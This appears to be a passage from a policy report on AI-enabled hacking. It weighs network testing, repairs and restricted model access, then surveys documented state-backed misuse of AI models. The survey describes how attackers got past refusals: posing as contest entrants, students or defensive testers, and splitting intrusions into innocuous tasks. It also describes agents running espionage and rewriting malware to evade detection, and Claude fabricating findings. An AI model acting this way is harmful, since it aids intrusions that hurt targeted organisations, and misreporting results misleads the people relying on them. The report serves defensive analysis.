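That forgotten account gives supporters of testing their best argument. A type of weakness may be well known, but the owner of a network may not know that it exists there and cannot put it on a repair list without looking for it. Default passwords are a well-known weakness, yet CISA's red team still found one in use. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can now find in minutes.

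Testing can also change the order of repairs. The four questions in Directive 26-04 are a sensible way to rank software flaws, but they rate each flaw separately. Suppose that three of the county's 240 weaknesses, all of them minor, together lead from a public website to its tax records. On a list sorted by individual risk, the technicians might not reach any of them for a year. A test that follows the whole route gives them a reason to fix one this week, and that may be enough to close the route to an intruder, even though they still make only ten repairs a month. The complaint about longer lists also doesn't apply to retesting after a repair, because a retest adds to the list only if the repair failed.

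The British government is already using AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and then moved into live government systems, where AI found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", Martin reports. The figure doesn't show how many of these issues were real or whether departments would have found the worst ones without AI. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks, and plans a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. Critics could fairly ask how much of that money would have done more good if spent on replacing old systems.

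Hutchins still recommends testing through "assumed-breach" exercises, in which a red team starts with an employee's account or computer and tries to reach what a real attacker would want. He would judge the result by whether built-in protections or automatic rules stop the team without an analyst having to notice. An AI agent could run part of such an exercise. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, also wants more testing of how well systems withstand disruption, and said that talk of an AI "vulnpocalypse" may have pushed such testing aside (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

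The disagreement is mostly about whether to test or make repairs first, and the answer probably depends on the network. If every employee has administrator rights and nobody has installed patches since spring, a test will mainly confirm what the technicians already know, so they should fix those problems first. Testing becomes more valuable once the obvious repairs are under way and the remaining problems are hard to see or rank.

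### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful evidence would come from real intrusions. For each one, investigators could record whether the weakness that let the intruder in was already on the owner's repair list. If it usually was, repairs should be funded first. If owners usually did not know about the weakness, the case for testing is much stronger. Official statements that attackers use "nothing new" do not settle this question, because owners may not know that their own systems have a familiar kind of weakness.

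A state could also check whether AI testing improves on the federal rules for ranking weaknesses. It would rank a department's weaknesses under those rules, run an AI test, and count how many of the attack routes the test found depended on flaws already due for repair within three days. If nearly all did, the test added little to the ranking.

A randomized trial would be better still. A state could randomly split 60 similar counties into two equal groups. One group would get extra repair staff, while the state would spend the same amount on AI testing for the other and leave repairs to its existing staff. After a year, an independent red team would try to break into all 60. The state should compare how far the red team got, how long it took, and how many real intrusions each group had suffered. The number of vulnerabilities found would be a poor measure, since the counties with AI testing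 would almost certainly report more.

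## The case for restricting hacking tools and models

The arguments for testing networks and for repairing known weaknesses first both assume that attackers will have capable AI. Supporters of restriction think AI companies and governments can still delay attackers' access to it. An agent that can break into one county's network with permission can also break into another's without it, so supporters want the strongest models to go first, or only, to defenders whose identity and purpose have been checked. ARTEX is an example of the danger, since its developer published it for authorised testing and intruders then used it against governments.

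### Project Glasswing

The first large scheme of this kind began on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

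Giving software makers access first is sensible because they issue the patches. If Mythos finds a flaw in Windows, only Microsoft can issue the patch, which then protects every county that installs it. A county that found the same flaw could only report it and wait. Early access for software makers can therefore help governments that have no access themselves, provided the makers issue patches before attackers find the same flaws.

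Partners could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws, and to run penetration tests. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial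 Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### OpenAI's checks on users

OpenAI started from a different principle. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, OpenAI verifies who users are, partly by automated checks, and relaxes its models' safeguards for those who pass. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them.

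By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Suppose a county has patched its login server and wants to confirm that a known exploit no longer works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would probably refuse to write the exploit. The same model would write it for a verified defender to use in a closed test environment. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stricter checks, would run it against a live server. This version differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable.

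The first participants OpenAI named were all companies, mostly banks and security firms, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI also gave the previous version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models, so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. On 9 June it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. Fable's safeguards block most security work. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can now use that model, but only vetted users may use it with weaker safeguards.

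Since October, Anthropic has offered this access in three tiers, and Glasswing's members have moved to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking and ranking vulnerabilities, responding to incidents | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and red-team exercises | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
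| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

To apply for the middle tier, a government red team has to name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It also has to show competence, for example with members' professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Its members need background checks, phishing-resistant logins and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the highest tier together.

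These are reasonable conditions for giving someone a tool that can break into networks. A well-run state technology office could meet them, but most counties could not.

### Access for state and local governments

Anthropic named no state or local governments as Glasswing members in April. Some could be among the 150 unnamed organisations, but this is unlikely because the company emphasises attacks that affect 100 million people.

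In June Anthropic instead offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments a $15 million programme that StateScoop describes as distinct from Glasswing. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 in credits. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) presents this as access to Mythos, but the models and products SC Media lists are already on general sale, including Claude Opus 4.8. According to GovTech, Anthropic capped the group at 100 members; the United States has about 90,000 local governments, counting school and special districts.

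OpenAI's main effort for these governments is a pilot that the Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit, announced on 3 September. Participants use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to deal with first, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). SC Media also reports that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees.

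In August, Anthropic made Mythos available indirectly by using it in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. The customer sees the results but cannot give the model instructions, so a thief who took over the account could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this carries much less risk than direct access. But this compromise does little for a county that buys all its software and whose worst weakness is a badly configured server.

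Direct access came last, beginning on 6 October, when Anthropic opened applications for the three tiers, all of which include Mythos, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The published conditions for government red teams don't limit eligibility to federal agencies, so in principle a state could apply about six months after Microsoft got the model. On 30 November Anthropic also made Mythos 5.2 available to verified American public-sector teams in a version of Amazon's cloud built for sensitive government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

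### The US government's interventions

The U.S. government also began to influence who could use the models. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. Otto, a journalist at CyberScoop, described the order as scaled back.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company turned off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig saw an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

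The directive did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's own account, and the company had a commercial reason to play down the problem.

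If the description is accurate, though, it shows how hard it is to separate defence from attack. Fixing flaws in code is one of the most ordinary things a defender can ask a model to do. Safeguards strict enough to block that request would also stop a county's programmer from using the model to repair the county's website.

Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that by 27 June the government had agreed to let selected organisations have Mythos back. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Vetted defenders had been without the newest model for two to three weeks. The directive did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which CISA had just received.

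Federal agencies had other difficulties getting the model. Axios reported that in April the NSA was using Mythos even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that in June technology leaders at several agencies still lacked clear White House direction on how to obtain and use the model. Vetted access works badly if the government's own defenders are slow to get through the vetting.

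### How the capability spreads

The main objection to restriction is that other developers will soon build comparable models. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan argues that Mythos belongs to "a capability class that is likely to diffuse". Tuncdogan notes that OpenAI had already introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and that the Chinese security company 360 had reported significant progress with its own vulnerability-discovery system. American vetting rules do not apply to 360, although the company's account of its progress does not show that its system matches Mythos.

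Anthropic largely agrees that these abilities will spread. In June 2026 it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Its own results show how quickly a restricted ability can appear in other models. With safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use.

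Safeguards still restrict public access to Opus 5.5's full capabilities, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot revoke that person's access.

Attackers can also get commercial models from illegal resellers. Martin reported that the NCSC's November warning named these resellers alongside cheap open models. A reseller can pass an identity check, or take over the account of someone who has, and then sell access to people who would have failed. This helps explain why Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for penetration testers and will stop accepting long-lived access keys, even in its lowest tier, from 15 December. A stolen key that expires within days is worth less to a reseller. The companies can also watch for misuse, which is why Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days.

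Neither problem shows that attackers have anything as good as Mythos. Restricting the best models would probably have done little to stop the attacks of autumn 2026, which exploited familiar weaknesses. But restricting them could delay attacks in which an intruder uses AI to find zero-days in software that thousands of governments run.

### The older dispute over Metasploit

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish attack tools. In 2003 H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free framework for writing and running exploits that grew to include a large public collection of them. Critics objected that it let people with little skill use attacks that others had worked out. Defenders of publication replied that criminals already shared exploits privately, and that administrators could use published exploits to check whether a patch had worked and to show reluctant managers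 that the danger was real.

Metasploit became a standard tool for both attackers and defenders. The RUSI commentary argues that AI tools will follow the same path. Earlier automation did not make hacking effortless for everyone, and skilled people remained valuable because they could do what the tools could not. Tuncdogan expects the greatest disruption before defenders adapt. This gives some support to a temporary restriction, although the commentary instead recommends that defenders adopt the tools quickly.

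The comparison with Metasploit is weaker for agentic frameworks. A Metasploit user had to choose an exploit, aim it at a suitable system and work out what to do next, whereas an ARTEX user sets the objective and leaves most of those decisions to the model. This weakens the old argument that a tool is only as dangerous as the person using it.

Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks by skilled intruders, is a closer precedent for vetting. Its maker screened buyers, but criminals used pirated copies for years, and in 2023 Microsoft and the maker asked a US court for permission to shut down servers running them. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI never receive a copy of the model, so no one can pirate it without stealing it from the company. If the company closes a reseller's account, the reseller's customers also lose access. Vetting should therefore work better for hosted AI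 than it did for Cobalt Strike, but it can't stop people from using a framework or an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

### What the delay bought

The length of the head start depends on when it is taken to end. Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from the public entirely for only two months, from April until it released Fable 5. It limited their use for security work to a small group for six months, until October. The most important date is when attackers can freely use a model as good as Mythos Preview was in April. In late November Brad Medairy of the defence contractor Booz Allen said American models still had a clear lead in discovering vulnerabilities. If he was right, the head start over foreign rivals had lasted nearly eight months. But Booz Allen took part in Anthropic's early access programme, and Anthropic published the remark in its own announcement.

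A head start helps defenders only if software makers issue patches and owners install them before it ends. Glasswing partners used theirs to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Repairs are harder to count, but a researcher at the security company VulnCheck could find only 217, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

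Late access to Mythos has hurt local governments less than one might expect. They cannot patch Windows themselves, but they benefit when Microsoft does. They probably don't need the best model to find default passwords and forgotten accounts, since slightly weaker models did about as well in the British hackathons. Mythos also became cheaper while they waited. Version 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two-thirds less than in April.

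The safeguards on ordinary models may be a bigger problem. A county that asks a publicly available Claude model to run a penetration test on its own network will probably be refused, while an intruder with a downloaded model and a free framework will not be. The county can apply for Defense Access and hear back in about two days, but that tier does not include penetration tests. It needs its own red team for those, or a testing firm that has passed Anthropic's checks and has separate approval to work for clients.

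A state could reduce this gap by applying once and running the tests for its counties. Its technology office would have to meet the requirements for Red Team Access, and Anthropic might treat tests of a county's network as work for a customer, which needs separate approval. The company aims to decide such requests in about a week. Each county would then have to give written permission, but would not have to recruit a red team or go through the vetting itself.

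## How state-backed hackers used AI from 2023 to mid-2026

Evidence on how state-backed hackers use AI comes mainly from AI companies, which can see the requests sent to the models they host. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published accounts of hackers they found among their users. In the earliest accounts, the hackers used chatbots for research and translation. By September 2025, an AI agent was doing most of the technical work in at least one espionage campaign, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

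### Research, translation and phishing text

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five groups that had used OpenAI's models: two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company already tracked the servers and accounts that the groups used. It passed this information to OpenAI, which looked for matching activity on its service and closed the accounts involved.

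Most of the requests were mundane. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, belongs to the military intelligence unit that a US indictment blamed for the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails. It asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly because of the war in Ukraine, and asked for help with simple scripts. The North Korean group looked for think tanks and experts on the country's nuclear programme and drafted text, probably for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. The Iranian group wrote a phishing email that claimed to come from a development agency, and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. One of the Chinese groups, Salmon Typhoon, translated technical papers and asked about intelligence agencies and well-known people. The model refused when the group asked for code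 that looked malicious.

People still did the hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that its models gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from other tools, and Microsoft had found no significant attack that used the models it monitored. OpenAI's conclusion was a fair reading of what GPT-4 could do, but it was based on five groups and one company's service.

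### What Google found

Google can see more of what state-backed hackers do than most AI companies can. It can examine requests to its Gemini models, samples of malicious software, and the networks of organisations that hire its investigators after an attack.

The most novel case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. In June 2025, Google saw APT28, a widely used name for Forest Blizzard, using the new program against Ukraine. Malware ordinarily contains its own instructions, but this program requested instructions from Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, for gathering information about the computer and copying documents from it. It then ran them without anyone checking. However, people had written the program, decided in advance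 what it would request, and got it onto the victim's computer. Spies' malware has also done the same task for decades. Google learned all this from the program's code, and Ukraine's national response team had reported the same malware under another name.

Hackers used Gemini in more familiar ways, according to Google's records. One Chinese-linked group asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. When Gemini refused, the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest and got some help. An Iranian group, MuddyWater, posed as a student with a university project. It also gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

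In the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google could more often connect a request to Gemini with a later attack. One group, which Google could not attribute to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and soon after sent phishing messages to the same accounts, mainly in Ukraine and the defence sector. The Chinese group APT31 pretended to be doing security research and had Gemini analyse vulnerabilities and draw up test plans for specific American targets. Another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week, often to fix the group's own code. Google had still seen no "breakthrough capabilities" among state groups.

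Three months later, the May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described larger-scale work. A North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thought managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. In Ukraine, Russian-linked intruders used malware that contained harmless AI-written code as camouflage. One program checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time, apparently to resemble ordinary administrative software.

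The May edition also described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI, but it came from criminals. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, so it worked only for an intruder who already had a valid password. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented a planned mass attack.

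### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code, its coding agent, and spent ten days investigating the operation's extent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. It said it had closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations where appropriate.

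To get Claude to take part, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and said it was helping with a defensive test. They had also built software that divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. A model cannot verify a user's employer or purpose from the text of a request, which is one reason to check users' identities separately.

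An operator began by specifying a target. Several copies of Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. They did most of this with ordinary, freely available testing tools. People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to move further into a network, and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, where Claude copied a database, it worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

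Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pattern and pace of requests, which at times reached several per second, too fast for a person to type, so software was clearly driving the operation. The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not define a unit of work. Claude's records might not show the effort of building the attack software and choosing 30 targets, and a two-minute decision to break into a ministry matters more than an hour of scanning. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* said Anthropic had found the first documented "fully automated cyberattack", but the company had only called it largely automated.

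Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Critics of the disclosure

Some security professionals objected that they could not check any of this. The blogger at mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had published no code, recordings of network traffic, or indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that defenders can look for in their own records. Yet the blogger thought the report described the method well enough for a capable hacker to copy it. The blogger also asked why Chinese spies who wanted secrecy would use an American company's service when they had plenty of Chinese models.

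The complaint about evidence is fair, because only Anthropic could see the Claude records. Outsiders could not check its attribution or its estimate of 80–90%. The company appears not to have answered its critics directly. Its next major report, in September 2026, included technical indicators, but for other operations.

Google found in May 2026 that a group linked to China had obtained software for pooling accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least some Chinese hackers evidently thought American models were worth the risk.

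### Intrusions in Thailand and Afghanistan

In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io, a company that tracks hackers' servers, were following a known piece of malware when they found a server in Hong Kong whose files the attackers had accidentally left open to anyone. Their report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), describes 2,431 files, including stolen source code, notes in Simplified Chinese and hundreds of logs from AI tools. The logs are better evidence of AI use than an AI company's account of its users because they are the attackers' own records.

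The operators had broken into a Thai government system and copied the names, positions and national identity numbers of government employees. In Afghanistan, they had compromised an application that citizens use to send complaints to the government. They had also breached two Taiwanese companies and scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries.

According to Hunt.io, Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of the work between sessions, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reasoning. The AI revised exploits after failed attempts and built copies of login pages to steal passwords. Claude Code is software that users can connect to models from other companies, so the published findings do not settle whether an Anthropic model was involved. People had written standing instructions for the agent, and test entries in the Thai database suggest that someone also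 worked there by hand. Hunt.io thought that several operators were working separately because the file names were inconsistent.

The operators also took some interest in American local government. They had copied the login page for the Council of the District of Columbia and made an unfinished copy of a contact form from Delaware County, Pennsylvania. Hunt.io found no confirmed intrusion in the United States. It suggested that the operators wanted what residents and businesses write in the county's form, which would match their interest in Afghan citizens' complaints.

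A month later, Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko found another exposed server that held files from an intrusion into Thailand's finance ministry. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) reports that the operator had set a general-purpose AI agent to work without asking for approval, even before potentially dangerous commands. The agent looked for ways to gain administrator rights and listed documents, including personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io found no evidence that the files had left the network.

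The researchers recovered only five logs from the agent, all of them about work inside the ministry. They could not tell how the operator had got in, so the case is good evidence that AI can explore a system unattended but little evidence of whether it can manage the first break-in. There were also hundreds of other files, including scripts for particular ministry systems, and it isn't clear how much of this material the agent produced.

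### The Russian-aligned campaign of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most extensive espionage campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and makers of military drones. Anthropic's count includes some organisations that appeared only in the operator's plans or reconnaissance, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says the campaign "hit" more than 20.

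AI helped at every stage. It collected public information about targets, set up websites and servers for phishing, watched for victims who had fallen for the messages, and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software recognised one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents altered the program and tested it until the software no longer detected it. A new detection rule normally slows attackers down because someone has to rewrite the tool. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", rewrite their tools faster than defenders can issue new rules.

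A person made each targeting decision and otherwise mainly adjusted the automated workflows. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and took the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It stole email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

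As in 2025, Anthropic knew about the AI's role from its own records of Claude use, but other investigators had seen part of the same activity. The group had compromised companies that run guest wifi for hotels to reach travelling officials and drone makers, and Microsoft had described that method in July. This makes the September case easier to believe than the 2025 one, at least for that part of the campaign. The group used models that were on general sale, and none of its work involved Anthropic's restricted Mythos models.

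### State-backed or linked to a country

News reports often treat "Chinese-speaking", "China-linked" and "Chinese state-sponsored" as the same thing. Only "state-sponsored" means that a government was involved, while a link to a country may be no more than the language of someone's notes. The published accounts of 2025 and 2026 vary a great deal in what they claim:

| Operation | Published attribution | Main clues made public |
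|---|---|---|
| Malware that consulted Qwen, 2025 | APT28, backed by the Russian government | Google's long-term tracking of the group |
| Campaign against 30 organisations, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Little beyond its targets, resources and organisation |
| Thai and Afghan intrusions, 2026 | Probably based in China, no group named | Language, Hong Kong servers, choice of targets |
| Thai finance ministry, 2026 | No state named | Hong Kong server, a Chinese word in a password |
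| Campaign against Ukraine and drone makers, 2026 | Linked to the Russian state | A Russian-speaking operator, methods, targets |

For the last of these, Anthropic said its attribution was "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. This is a weaker claim than saying Midnight Blizzard was responsible. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) similarly called the campaign "suspected Russia-linked".

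Anthropic's September report also describes a group of Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, who used Claude against about 50 organisations, including several government agencies. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive operations at a Chinese security company. The group's agents searched network equipment for flaws around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Other agents collected foreign military documents of the kind an intelligence service would want. But when members worked on an intrusion by hand, the victims were all in China, which would be odd for a foreign espionage unit. Anthropic did not attribute the group to the state. Its members may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio.

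Investigators used to treat an operation's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic no longer considers this sign reliable, and a breach of nine Mexican government bodies supports that view. The security company Gambit attributed the breach to a single operator, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026). Claude carried out about 75% of the commands that the operator ran remotely on the victims' machines. Investigators who judged the breach by its scale alone might well have suspected a government.

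### Differences between the four countries

The four countries' hackers mostly used AI for work they were already doing. Google reported that one North Korean group used Gemini to research cryptocurrency wallets and write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. Another, which poses as corporate recruiters, used it to look up jobs and salaries at defence companies. APT45's bulk testing of exploits differed from this earlier work, and suggests that North Korea wants to get into more systems without having to deceive anyone.

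Iranian groups focused on targeting individuals. The state-backed group APT42 gave Gemini the biographies of its targets and asked for a persona that would get them to reply. It also tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions about stolen personal data, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. Such a tool could be more useful against dissidents than against a government network.

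Chinese groups used AI in the widest range of ways. One used Gemini to learn about unfamiliar cloud systems, and APT27 used it to develop software that probably managed a network of relay devices to hide where its intrusions came from. Several used AI to look for new vulnerabilities in equipment such as routers. Russian groups appear less often in Google's records of Gemini use, but their use of AI shows up more often in malware found in Ukraine.

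Part of this pattern may come from how investigators work. Ukraine has years of practice in analysing Russian malware, so its analysts are likely to find AI features in it. A Russian group that used AI only to translate documents in Moscow would leave much less evidence. Investigators also track more groups from China than from the other countries, which alone would produce a longer list of uses.

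### Whether noisy automation suits spies

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, has suggested, much as Fabian did, that noisy automation may suit criminals better than spies. A criminal who plans to demand a ransom has to announce the theft anyway, and needs to stay hidden only until the data has been stolen.

In one case from Anthropic's September report, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The attackers cared more about speed than secrecy. The spying group GTG-1002 used similar automation, and its sustained activity exposed it.

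But Anthropic detected them because it could see their requests. It did not say whether any of the victims had noticed the intrusions. The same operation on a private model might have gone undetected for longer if it was discreet inside the victims' networks. The Russian-aligned campaign also used automation to avoid detection. Its software disguised malware and kept victims from noticing that someone else was reading their WhatsApp messages. Hultquist's point holds for agents that try everything quickly, but applies less to an agent that a patient operator uses for a few well-defined jobs.

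### What AI companies cannot see

An AI company can report only on requests that reach its own service. If a state group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, or an intelligence service trains its own model, no AI company receives the requests or has an account to close. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude, but thought that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across other leading models. That was a plausible guess, and Hunt.io's discoveries have since given it some support.

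Investigators usually learn about private use of AI from traces left elsewhere, such as in hackers' code or on their servers. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that attacks governments and defence organisations, used AI to improve a published exploit so that it could search for vulnerable websites on a large scale. The group had installed a coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance on its control server, and comments in its code looked AI-written. American AI companies may not have seen any of this activity. Hackers who remove such comments and secure their servers would leave even less evidence.

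State-backed hackers' use of hosted models can also be hard to recognise. Google found Chinese-linked groups trying to register and cancel premium accounts automatically, and pooling accounts from several providers, which may leave each company seeing only part of an operation. A request to fix a script or explain a router's software also looks ordinary unless the company already knows who sent it. Microsoft recognised the five groups' requests in 2024 because it separately knew which servers they used.

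Even when a company recognises an operation, it often can't see what happened next. Google found that a Chinese group had used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan, and later saw similar targets in one of the group's campaigns, but did not see an attack on the same people. Investigators at a victim's network can see what the intruder did there, but may be unable to tell whether a person or a model chose each step.

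The companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic said that its September cases were the most notable and did not represent typical misuse, so a rise in striking cases between 2024 and 2026 does not measure how quickly state use has grown. An AI company also benefits from showing that it catches hackers and that its models are powerful enough to matter for defence, and Anthropic's 2025 account ends by recommending that security teams use AI. None of this makes the cases false, but they are better evidence of what at least a few groups have done than of how common such use is.

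### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC has twice forecast how AI would affect hacking. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years and graded how much AI would help different kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack. The agency expected the most capable states to gain most in phishing and handling stolen data, and somewhat less in reconnaissance. It judged that there was a "realistic possibility" that AI would help them build malware and exploits, and expected only minimal help with moving through a network after the first break-in.

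Much of this was right. Many of the state-backed cases Google reported up to the end of 2025 involved reconnaissance, phishing and coding, and the attackers mostly improved on old techniques. The NCSC also thought advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and the malware that queried Qwen became known in June 2025.

The forecast was wrong about movement through networks. In September 2025, four months before the two-year forecast period ended, Claude was testing stolen passwords across victims' systems and working out what each one gave access to. The NCSC had also expected sophisticated use to require good training data as well as money and expertise. GTG-1002 needed expertise to build its software, but it used a commercial model that someone else had trained. However, the agency had assumed no major breakthrough in AI and warned that these barriers might become less important as better models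 spread.

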